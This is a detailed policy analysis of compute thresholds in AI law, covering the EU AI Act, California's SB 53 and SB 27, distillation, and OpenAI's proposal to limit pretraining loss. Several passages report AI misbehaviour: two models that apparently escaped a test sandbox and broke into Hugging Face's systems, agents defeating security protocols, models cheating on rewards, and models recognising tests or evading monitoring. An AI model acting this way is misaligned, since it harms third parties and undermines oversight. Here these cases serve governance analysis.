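The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and, among other changes, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. The official consolidated text of Article 51 from later that month shows no amendment to the threshold, and no delegated act appears to have changed it since.

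However, enforcement has begun. The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained its powers over providers on August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, test models, order providers to withdraw them, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026).

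Providers still count their own training operations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a November open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked the EU to build the capacity to check companies' statements about compute use and test results. Erben and colleagues suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This would catch crude false reports, but it would also flag honest developers with better algorithms, who would then have to disclose their methods to clear themselves.

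### The case for a threshold

Heim and Koessler defend the count as a first filter mainly because it is available before there is a model to test. They add that it is hard to avoid, because training with much less compute normally produces a worse model, at least with the methods available at the time. They would base the choice of safety measures on evaluations.

Heim also co-wrote the Joint Research Centre study, which adds that outsiders can check the figure without seeing the model, by comparing it with the hardware used, and that the burden falls on well-funded companies. The second point is weaker now. At 40% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million hours on H100s. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that costs about $14 million, which many companies far from the frontier could afford.

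Some mistakes by a filter are acceptable if they can be corrected. The Act lets the provider of a harmless model above the threshold contest its status, and lets the Commission designate a dangerous one below it. The second correction is less dependable because the Commission has to learn of the danger without a notification. Providers of open-source models below the threshold are also exempt from the duty to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, so the Office may have little information about those models.

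### Hooker's objection

Hooker, who wrote about the hardware lottery, made the main case against these rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to support a fixed threshold. Scaling laws predict a model's loss but are a poor guide to which abilities will appear at a given scale. Better data, fine-tuning and more compute at inference can improve a model with little or no effect on its pretraining compute.

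One of her examples is Meta's Llama 3 8B (2024), which outperformed Falcon 180B (2023), a model with over 20 times as many parameters. By the simple formula, training took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and about 4 × 10^24 for Falcon. A threshold between the two would have covered only the weaker model.

Defenders of thresholds can answer that the two models are a year apart. Among models released at about the same time, those trained with more compute are still usually more capable, and when better methods save compute, developers tend to use it for larger training runs. Regulators can therefore still use a threshold to identify the leading models of the day if it is kept up to date. But Hooker is concerned with how dangerous a model is, not how it ranks against others. If a model from 2024 was dangerous because it could help with a cyberattack, a 2026 model with the same skill is just as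 dangerous even if it was trained with less compute, unless defences have improved.

The disagreement matters because the two aims require opposite changes to the threshold, and a fixed 10^25 soon fails both. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute for notable models grew four to five times a year between 2018 and 2024. If that growth had continued for three years after EU negotiators reached final agreement on the Act in December 2023, a threshold meant to stay the same distance from the frontier would have had to rise by a factor of 64 to 125. If better algorithms had doubled what a given amount of training compute could achieve every nine months, the gain over the same period would have been 16-fold, and a threshold meant to catch a fixed level of ability would have had to fall to about 6 × 10^23. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models,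 which supports raising the threshold.

By 2025 supporters of thresholds had conceded part of Hooker's case. Erben and colleagues accept that reasoning at inference, synthetic data and self-play, in which a model learns by competing against itself, have weakened the link between pretraining compute and ability. They propose raising the threshold to 10^26 operations, reviewing it twice a year and perhaps setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Their proposal would identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which the AI Office might have enough staff to examine. Hooker had also called for thresholds that change as the field advances, but she wanted regulators to combine compute with other measures of risk.

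Such a filter can miss a model like DeepSeek's R1, which was among the strongest reasoning models in the world when it came out. If the team's work on V3 took 3.3–4.1 × 10^24 FLOP and later training made up a fifth of R1's total, R1 took about 4–5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the present threshold or less. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would exclude more such models. California's law already uses that figure and leaves out some recent Claude models.

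Events in 2026 also give the defenders some support. Uuk reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of serious safety incidents that autumn, and any sensible compute threshold would identify both companies. The evidence therefore favours keeping the count as an early way to identify which companies to question, but it does not justify treating a model below the threshold as safe.

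Article 51 also allows the Commission to identify high-impact capabilities with benchmarks. A companion study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes doing this with principal components analysis, a statistical method that condenses many benchmark scores into a few numbers that account for most of the differences between models. Such a measure would have identified R1 if its scores were high enough, regardless of how much compute its training used. But it requires a finished model, or at least a forecast of its scores, whereas a developer can report a compute budget before training starts.

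## California's threshold and the Claude models that fall below it

California's law on advanced AI also counts training operations, but its threshold of 10^26 is ten times the EU's. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some at the frontier of ability, with fewer operations than California's threshold. The state's legislators had wanted to cover the most advanced systems and spare smaller companies behind the frontier.

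### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. A company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A California Assembly committee added the revenue test in July 2025, initially at $100 million, to avoid burdening small startups.

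| All frontier developers | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|
| Publish a short report on each new frontier model, including its intended uses and restrictions | Add summaries of risk assessments to that report |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year |
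| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Do not punish safety employees who report serious dangers | Give those employees an anonymous way to report |

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades control. Only large frontier developers face the Act's civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation.

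Most of these duties apply model by model. A company with one model above the threshold does not have to publish a report on its next model if that one took 9 × 10^25 operations. It also does not have to report incidents involving the smaller model, although the Act encourages it to. Employee protections are broader, because they cover catastrophic risks from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models. An employee could therefore have legal protection for reporting a danger that the company had no duty to report.

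SB 53 gives much less detail on how to count compute than the European Commission's guidelines. It does not mention synthetic data or recalculated results, and it includes reinforcement learning without specifying which parts. In reinforcement learning, a model writes attempts, which takes about 2 FLOP per active weight for each token, and then learns from some of them, which takes about 6. If the developer keeps one attempt in four, writing takes about 8 FLOP per active weight for every token the model learns from. A developer that counted only the learning would leave out more than half of this stage's compute.

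### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have followed California with their own laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as relying on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Center for Data Innovation's August 2026 commentary, *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, compares how the three laws define the models they cover.

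| State | Law | Compute threshold | Models distilled from larger ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | No separate rule |
| New York | RAISE Act | Originally similar, with a minimum compute cost of $100 million; California's wording since March 2026 | Originally covered; provision removed in March 2026 |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Same as California's | No separate rule |

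New York's original cost test would have made the law depend on hardware again. At the prices assumed earlier for the EU threshold, 10^26 FLOP on H100s costs about $140 million. If better chips halved the cost of each operation, the same training run would cost $70 million and fall outside the law, even though the number of operations and the resulting model were unchanged. California's wording avoids this problem, but it lacks the provision on distilled models, so it leaves out small models that get much of their ability from a large one.

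### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, who co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws, posted on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, and many took much less. These included models that had advanced the frontier of ability.

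The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning, citing a later clarification on X. SB 53 counts that stage, so a figure for pretraining alone could have left a model's legal status open.

McCandlish did not name the models, give a compute figure for any of them or explain how Anthropic counts training compute. If a company builds a new model by further training an older one, SB 53 requires it to add the compute from both runs, so a figure for the latest run alone would be too low. It is also unclear whether Anthropic counts the compute used to generate a model's attempts during reinforcement learning or the training text that a larger model writes for a smaller one.

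"Most" also allows for exceptions among the strongest models. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter replying to backslashN, thinks the statement is consistent with Anthropic having used more than 10^26 FLOP to train its Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5. Nesov places Opus 4.5 to 4.8 below the threshold. These are guesses based on prices, hardware and published loss curves. Nesov had earlier put the initial training of the Opus 4 series at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which would be at least three times too high if those models are among those McCandlish meant.

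Anthropic remains a frontier developer under SB 53 as long as it has trained one model above the threshold. The Act's duties for individual models do not apply to Anthropic's models below the threshold, however capable they are. The company may still publish safety reports on them, but the Act would not require it.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, anticipated this soon after California passed the law, warning that better algorithms could bring more capable and riskier models below the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. It also pointed out that the threshold left out DeepSeek's latest models, even though US government testers had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than comparable American models.

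### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of ability that a training method yields per operation. Researchers measure a gain by how much more compute the old method would need to match the new one. If a new method reaches a given loss with 10^22 FLOP and the old one needs 3 × 10^22, the new method is three times as efficient at that loss.

Researchers can find this number with an ablation experiment, in which they train a model with and without a particular improvement and compare the results. This isolates the improvement's effect, but large runs are too expensive to repeat, so most of these experiments are small. Researchers can also collect published results from many years and fit a scaling law that includes the year as well as model size and data, treating the year's effect as the contribution of better methods. This covers large models,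 but the estimate can include other improvements from the same period, such as cleaner data.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used the second approach in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. From more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023, they estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which would halve the compute needed about every six months.

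If efficiency doubles every d months, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability after t months is:

compute needed = original compute × 2^(−t/d)

A fall from 10^26 to 10^25 is a factor of ten, or 3.32 doublings. At eight months each, that takes about 27 months.

| Efficiency doubles every | Gain in a year | Time for 10^26 FLOP to become 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 17 months |
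| 6 months | 4 times | 20 months |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 27 months |
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 47 months |

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. On the eight-month estimate, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model from that month with about 3 × 10^25 FLOP by December 2026.

Later work makes that calculation less certain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. In small ablation experiments, the main improvements of the period added up to less than a tenfold gain, and including others from the literature still left the total below 100-fold. The researchers attributed most of the rest to the switch from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The advantage of transformers grows with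 compute, and at the largest scales Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of about 6,900-fold.

Suppose a hypothetical old design and new design perform equally well at 10^18 FLOP, but above that, every tenfold increase in compute for the new design is worth a 10^1.2-fold increase for the old one. The new design is then 4 times as efficient at 10^21 FLOP, 16 times at 10^24, and 40 times at 10^26. A university group with a small cluster would see little of the gain that a large company reports.

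For a threshold between 10^25 and 10^26, dependence on scale matters less. In the example, a company that cuts its training run from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP still gets a 25-fold gain instead of a 40-fold one. The more serious problem for the forecast is that a single design change, the introduction of transformers in 2017, may have produced most of the past gain. If so, the average rate since 2012 is a poor guide to the next two years. Progress could be slower, or much faster if there is another such change.

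There is less evidence for 2026. The Center for Data Innovation names Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model above 10^26 operations. The Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 must have been more capable than Grok 3, and some of them took less compute. This is good evidence that ability per operation rose, but the two companies may differ in their data and in their use of reinforcement learning and larger teacher models. Nesov guesses that new pretraining methods available in 2026 are worth about a factor of three, without a controlled comparison to support it.

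The Center for Data Innovation also warns that a fixed threshold will eventually cover too many models. It cites an Epoch AI projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

### Distillation and the teacher's compute

Developers can also save compute through distillation, which means training a small student model on a larger teacher model's output. In the simplest form, the teacher writes answers and the student learns to predict them like any other text. If the developer has access to the teacher's probabilities, the student can learn those too. Each token then carries more information, because the probabilities can show that one word was 50% likely and another 44%, while a sentence from the web shows only which word came next.

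SB 53 does not mention teacher models. It counts the compute used for changes that a developer makes to "a preceding foundation model", but a student normally has its own weights, so its training is hard to describe as a change to the teacher. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 was pretrained partly by distillation from the larger Mythos 5. If so, Opus 4.8's own total of less than 10^26 operations would leave out much of the compute that produced its abilities.

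Suppose a company spends 3 × 10^26 FLOP on a teacher with 400 billion active parameters. The teacher writes 2 trillion tokens for a student with 40 billion active parameters, which trains on 20 trillion tokens in all. Four ways of counting give very different totals:

| What the student's total includes | FLOP | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own training | 4.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
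| Its own training and the teacher's writing | 6.4 × 10^24 | No | No |
| These and a tenth of the teacher's training, if there are ten students | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| These and all of the teacher's training | 3.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

If the teacher's training does not count, as under the EU guidelines, a company could train one very large model for internal use and sell only its students. SB 53 would still apply to the teacher, including its internal use, but the company would not have to publish a report on the models the public uses.

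Counting all of the teacher's compute toward each student's total would put even tiny students over the threshold. The EU's exemption avoids this. Developers also often can't find out how much compute another company's model took, and they may train on a teacher's output without knowing it, because AI-written text is now common on the web. Dividing the teacher's compute among its students avoids some of these problems but is arbitrary, since each student's total would fall whenever the company trained another student.

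The training compute total is most useful for deciding which models to examine. A rule could require a developer to disclose when it distils a student model from its own frontier model, and then to test the student, without adding the teacher's operations to the student's total. New York's original provision on distilled models was a step in that direction.

### California's two reviews

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The department has to recommend whether to change them so that they apply to models and developers at the frontier, and to large developers with ample resources. It must consider:

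- similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, and it must align with a federal definition if Congress adopts one that suits the Act's purposes
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government
- whether developers can tell before training or release that the Act will cover them
- how simple the definition is to apply
- whether outsiders can check the result

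The department can only make recommendations to the legislature, whereas the European Commission can change the EU threshold itself. The department accepted public comments until June 1, 2026, six months before McCandlish's post.

A count of operations does well on the criteria of early notice and simplicity, which are among the reasons Heim and Koessler favour it as a first filter. But it is hard for outsiders to check if well-informed observers can be wrong by a factor of three about a leading company's models. Revenue is easier to check, at least for a company that publishes audited accounts, but it reveals little about a particular model.

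A separate review followed a series of security failures. A California Assembly committee described how, in late July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

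That threshold may not be the one at 10^26 operations. SB 53 lists four kinds of reportable incident. Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as one that could injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this and only if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in with no injuries could fall outside all four however much compute was used to train the models, so lowering the compute threshold would not by itself close this gap.

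The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (September 2026) cites cases of AI agents working to defeat security protocols. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a state report in November recommended mandatory safety standards, independent testing throughout development, wider incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns. The report also recommended a power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor.

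### Lowering the threshold to 10^25

Anthropic favours a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. AB 1, a California bill introduced on December 7, would set SB 53's compute threshold at the same level. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB* that the bill would also place independent evaluators inside companies, strengthen enforcement and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz supports the bill and says it carries out recommendations from the November report.

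David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had already objected to the lower figure on November 30. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he argued the threshold would cover developers of less capable systems, who would find the costs harder to bear than large companies would. The article puts leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

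Four days later, McCandlish's post weakened the factual part of this objection. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 are below 10^26, and possibly below 10^25 too, so a threshold of 10^26 is too high to be a useful filter for them.

The concern about cost is stronger, since a well-funded startup could afford the $14 million or so that 10^25 FLOP costs. A revenue test only partly addresses this concern, because SB 53 applies some duties to every frontier developer regardless of revenue. If legislators lowered the threshold and kept that structure, a startup above 10^25 would have to publish model reports and report incidents. These duties are modest, and the Act's civil penalties do not apply to small developers, but a startup would still need to track its compute and know the law. Legislators could avoid the problem by keeping the threshold at 10^26 for small companies and lowering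 it to 10^25 for large ones.

The lower threshold would also go out of date. If efficiency doubles every eight months, in 27 months a developer will need only 10^24 operations to train a model equal to one that takes 10^25 today. A one-time change would therefore restore coverage for perhaps two years, and legislators would still need the annual review or an automatic schedule.

### Testing for spending or ability

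A threshold based on spending applies to a company regardless of how efficiently it trains. A developer that spends $1 billion a year on research remains covered even if it finds a way to train its models with a tenth of the compute. The proposed *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a ballot measure, lists several such tests alongside a threshold of 10^26 operations, including more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, more than $1 billion raised for AI development and more than 500 AI staff. It also requires the company to have a system with frontier capabilities.

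A company's spending is a poor guide to which of its models are dangerous, and a spending threshold can miss a small company that builds a strong model on someone else's open weights. Such a threshold works best for duties that apply to the whole company, such as protecting employees who report dangers or securing weights against theft.

The Center for Data Innovation would define frontier models by the abilities that make them dangerous. It wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, to develop this definition with the private sector and update it regularly. This would address Hooker's criticism of compute thresholds, because the definition would cover a distilled model that was good at cyberattacks and leave out a larger one that was not. But developers would learn a model's legal status only after testing it, and the result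 would depend on the inference budget and the software around the model. Limits based on pretraining loss would also avoid counting operations, but *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that this loss does not reflect reinforcement learning.

A workable law could use company size to determine who has to keep records and report, a low compute threshold to determine which models to test, and the test results to determine which models need strict safeguards.

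Congress has not settled on a definition. A House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, uses California's threshold. In November, Representative Lori Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act that adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, from December 4, compares the FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

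### SB 27: limiting the share of compute used for research

Another California bill from December 7, SB 27 (the Keeping Human Control of AI Act), uses compute to slow AI development rather than to single out models for safety reports. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that State Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta presented the bill at a joint press conference.

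*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the bill's two main limits, which would begin on April 1, 2027. The largest developers could use only a certain percentage of their compute for frontier AI research, including training, experiments and AI agents that do research. They would also have to wait for a set time after finishing a frontier model before using it to automate their own research. The bill does not yet specify the percentage or the length of the wait. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but they also criticize it in detail.

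The limits would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the previous 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The waiting period covers only models above 10^25 FLOP, and Lifland and colleagues fear that companies would do their research with smaller models instead. They think a newly trained model below 10^25 FLOP can probably already beat the older, larger models that companies could use after waiting several months.

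That claim holds only if progress is very fast or leading models are close to the threshold. A new 10^25 FLOP model could match a six-month-old 10^26 FLOP model only if efficiency doubled every 1.8 months, far faster than any of the estimates above. If the older model had used 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a doubling every 3.8 months would be enough. That is still faster than Amodei's guess, but McCandlish's statement that many Claude models used considerably less than 10^26 FLOP makes this case more plausible. Better reinforcement learning could close some of the remaining gap. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption.

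According to Lifland and colleagues, the bill counts operations but lets each developer choose the method, which gives companies with many kinds of chip more room to reduce their reported share of compute. A simple training threshold does not have this problem. Suppose a company does research on 100,000 older chips rated at 10^15 FLOP/s and serves customers on 100,000 newer ones rated at 2 × 10^15 for 16-bit numbers and 4 × 10^15 for 8-bit numbers. The older chips process 8-bit numbers no faster than 16-bit ones. The research chips run at 40% utilisation, while the chips serving customers reach only 10% of their 16-bit rating because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

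| Method | Research (FLOP/s) | Customers (FLOP/s) | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations actually performed | 4 × 10^19 | 2 × 10^19 | 67% |
| Capacity at 16 bits | 1 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^20 | 33% |
| Capacity at each chip's fastest rating | 1 × 10^20 | 4 × 10^20 | 20% |

With a limit of 50%, the same company would break the law under the first method and comply easily under the others. A common method would remove that choice, but the company could still lower its share by moving research to different chips. Chip-hours, money and electricity are possible alternatives, but each would favour a different mix of chips.

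Under the bill, developers would regularly publish their compute allocations, but independent verification would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the limit takes effect. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already includes a measure of how the company divides its compute. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures through access to its internal systems, but the company itself chooses the measure.

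## Measuring a model without counting compute: the 2026 proposal on pretraining loss

A count of training operations goes out of date as methods improve, which helps explain why most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below California's threshold. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies should compare models by how well they predict text after pretraining, and should base shared safety standards on the result. This measurement requires no information about chips or operations.

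### How to calculate loss

To measure a language model's loss, a tester takes a text that the model has not seen, looks up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative natural logarithms. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that the model gave "really" a probability of 25%, "like" 80% and "chocolate" 50%:

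loss = (1.386 + 0.223 + 0.693) / 3 = 0.77

This average is the cross-entropy loss, also known as log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.2, so the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 2.2 equally likely tokens. Lower values of both measures mean better predictions.

Pachocki treats prediction and compression as the same skill. With a suitable code, a token to which the model gave a probability of one half takes one bit to store, and one given a probability of one quarter takes two. A model with a loss of 0.77 could compress the text to about 1.1 bits per token.

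Loss depends on the weights and the test text, and hardly at all on the chip. When a model generates text, one rounding difference can change a token and everything after it. A tester measures loss on fixed text, so rounding can't change the tokens, and the small errors mostly cancel in the average. If rounding shifted the loss on each token at random by about 0.05, the average over a million tokens would move by only about 0.00005. Storing the weights in fewer bits can change the loss more, but that changes the model itself.

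Pretraining loss also doesn't depend on how the weights were produced. If a student model learned from a larger teacher, its loss reflects whatever it learned about predicting text, while a count of the operations used to train the student omits the teacher's training.

### OpenAI's curve and the proposed limits

Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5. The test text is code from OpenAI's own codebase that the company kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values:

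| Loss | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | A model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Further "transformative capabilities", not yet known |

Pachocki proposed "common limits", which developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. His example of a sufficient advance is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects current auditing methods to get worse as loss falls further, and models to recognise more often that someone is testing them (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He left the industry to agree on the first limit.

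Loss has an advantage over a compute threshold because it reflects better methods. If a company learns to reach a loss of 0.76 with a tenth of the earlier FLOP count, the loss figure stays the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR commentator who prefers loss for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

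### A sevenfold acceleration

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the curve. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about three years at the old rate and between five and six months at the new one.

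The size of the change depends on how one fits the trend. Techkoll's Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has since given a range of four to ten times. OpenAI also concedes that it has little held-out text. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely.

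He also has a more specific worry about the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, which OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer one has a larger vocabulary and tends to cut text into fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to guess. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the early part of the curve would look flatter than it should.

Even if the data are sound, they may reflect one company's recovery. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. The company then combined two years of research in a model code-named Spud, around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's graph. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not insist on it. Anthropic's curve gives it some support. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear,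 partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, replied to Pachocki on December 4. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, then compared it with a capability index to show what loss misses.

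A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the usual method, item response theory, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark on the same scale. In its common form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

The slope measures how sharply a benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, the expected score is 21% for a model rated 127 and 71% for a model rated 149. Models need not all take the same tests, because the method can rate a model from whatever results exist.

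Anthropic has its own version of the index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives these figures from Kaplan's post:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below a loss of 0.90 would have permitted o3 and forbidden GPT-4.5, which scored 12 points lower on the index. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss, but their index scores were 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI and Anthropic improved these models mainly after pretraining, through reinforcement learning. Loss also doesn't measure the benefit of longer reasoning during use, because testers measure it by running the pretrained model on a fixed text, with no problem to solve.

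Improvement in loss and in capability indexes has also sped up at different times. Mowshowitz reads the curve as showing that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the public Epoch index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. In 2026 loss began falling faster, but neither Epoch's index nor METR's shows a matching change in trend. In a preliminary note described by Techkoll, three METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens as well as in their base loss, and that OpenAI's progress has shifted between the two. If so, an index could rise fairly steadily even when the source of the gains changed.

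Lower loss sometimes accompanies greater ability. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored clearly above Fable 5.2, the company's best released model, on overall ability. So although Kaplan's figures show that loss is an incomplete measure, they don't settle whether a large fall in loss is a good warning of new abilities.

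### What a limit would do to development

The other two drawbacks Kaplan raises apply when pretraining loss is used as a limit, not just published as a statistic. Developers can change the number by altering how they train a model or how they format the test. A limit on pretraining alone would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan called possibly "a more dangerous path", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). A model trained with reinforcement learning can sometimes earn its rewards by cheating.

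Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on pretraining loss. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch index rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best open-weight models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35–75%. The estimate hardly changed whether the test text was code, web pages or other pretraining data. If the best models would otherwise gain 10 points a year, they would still gain about 5 under the limit. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would presumably put more effort into everything else, so one could hope for little more than a halving of the pace.

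Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, worry that a company under the limit could build up unused improvements to its pretraining methods through small experiments. If the company then broke the agreement, or someone stole its research, model ability could jump quickly. They also think it plausible that today's pretrained models are good enough for reinforcement learning to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still support the limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance, and see it as a first standard that companies could extend.

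Kaplan would combine several measures instead. oaoage lists these as overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating AI research, and adds that Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others. The Rupture Brief notes that he also raises the idea of outside evaluators working inside the companies, and that OpenAI's essays on the subject name no outside verifier. Anthropic had already published figures on how much of its research is done by AI and how well people oversee its agents.

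These measures come closer to the dangers that a pause is supposed to prevent, but they are harder to define than loss. A model's overall score on an index depends on the choice of benchmarks, the token budget and the harness. If Pachocki is right that models will increasingly recognise tests, an index could also understate what they can do.

### Tokenisers, test texts and gaming

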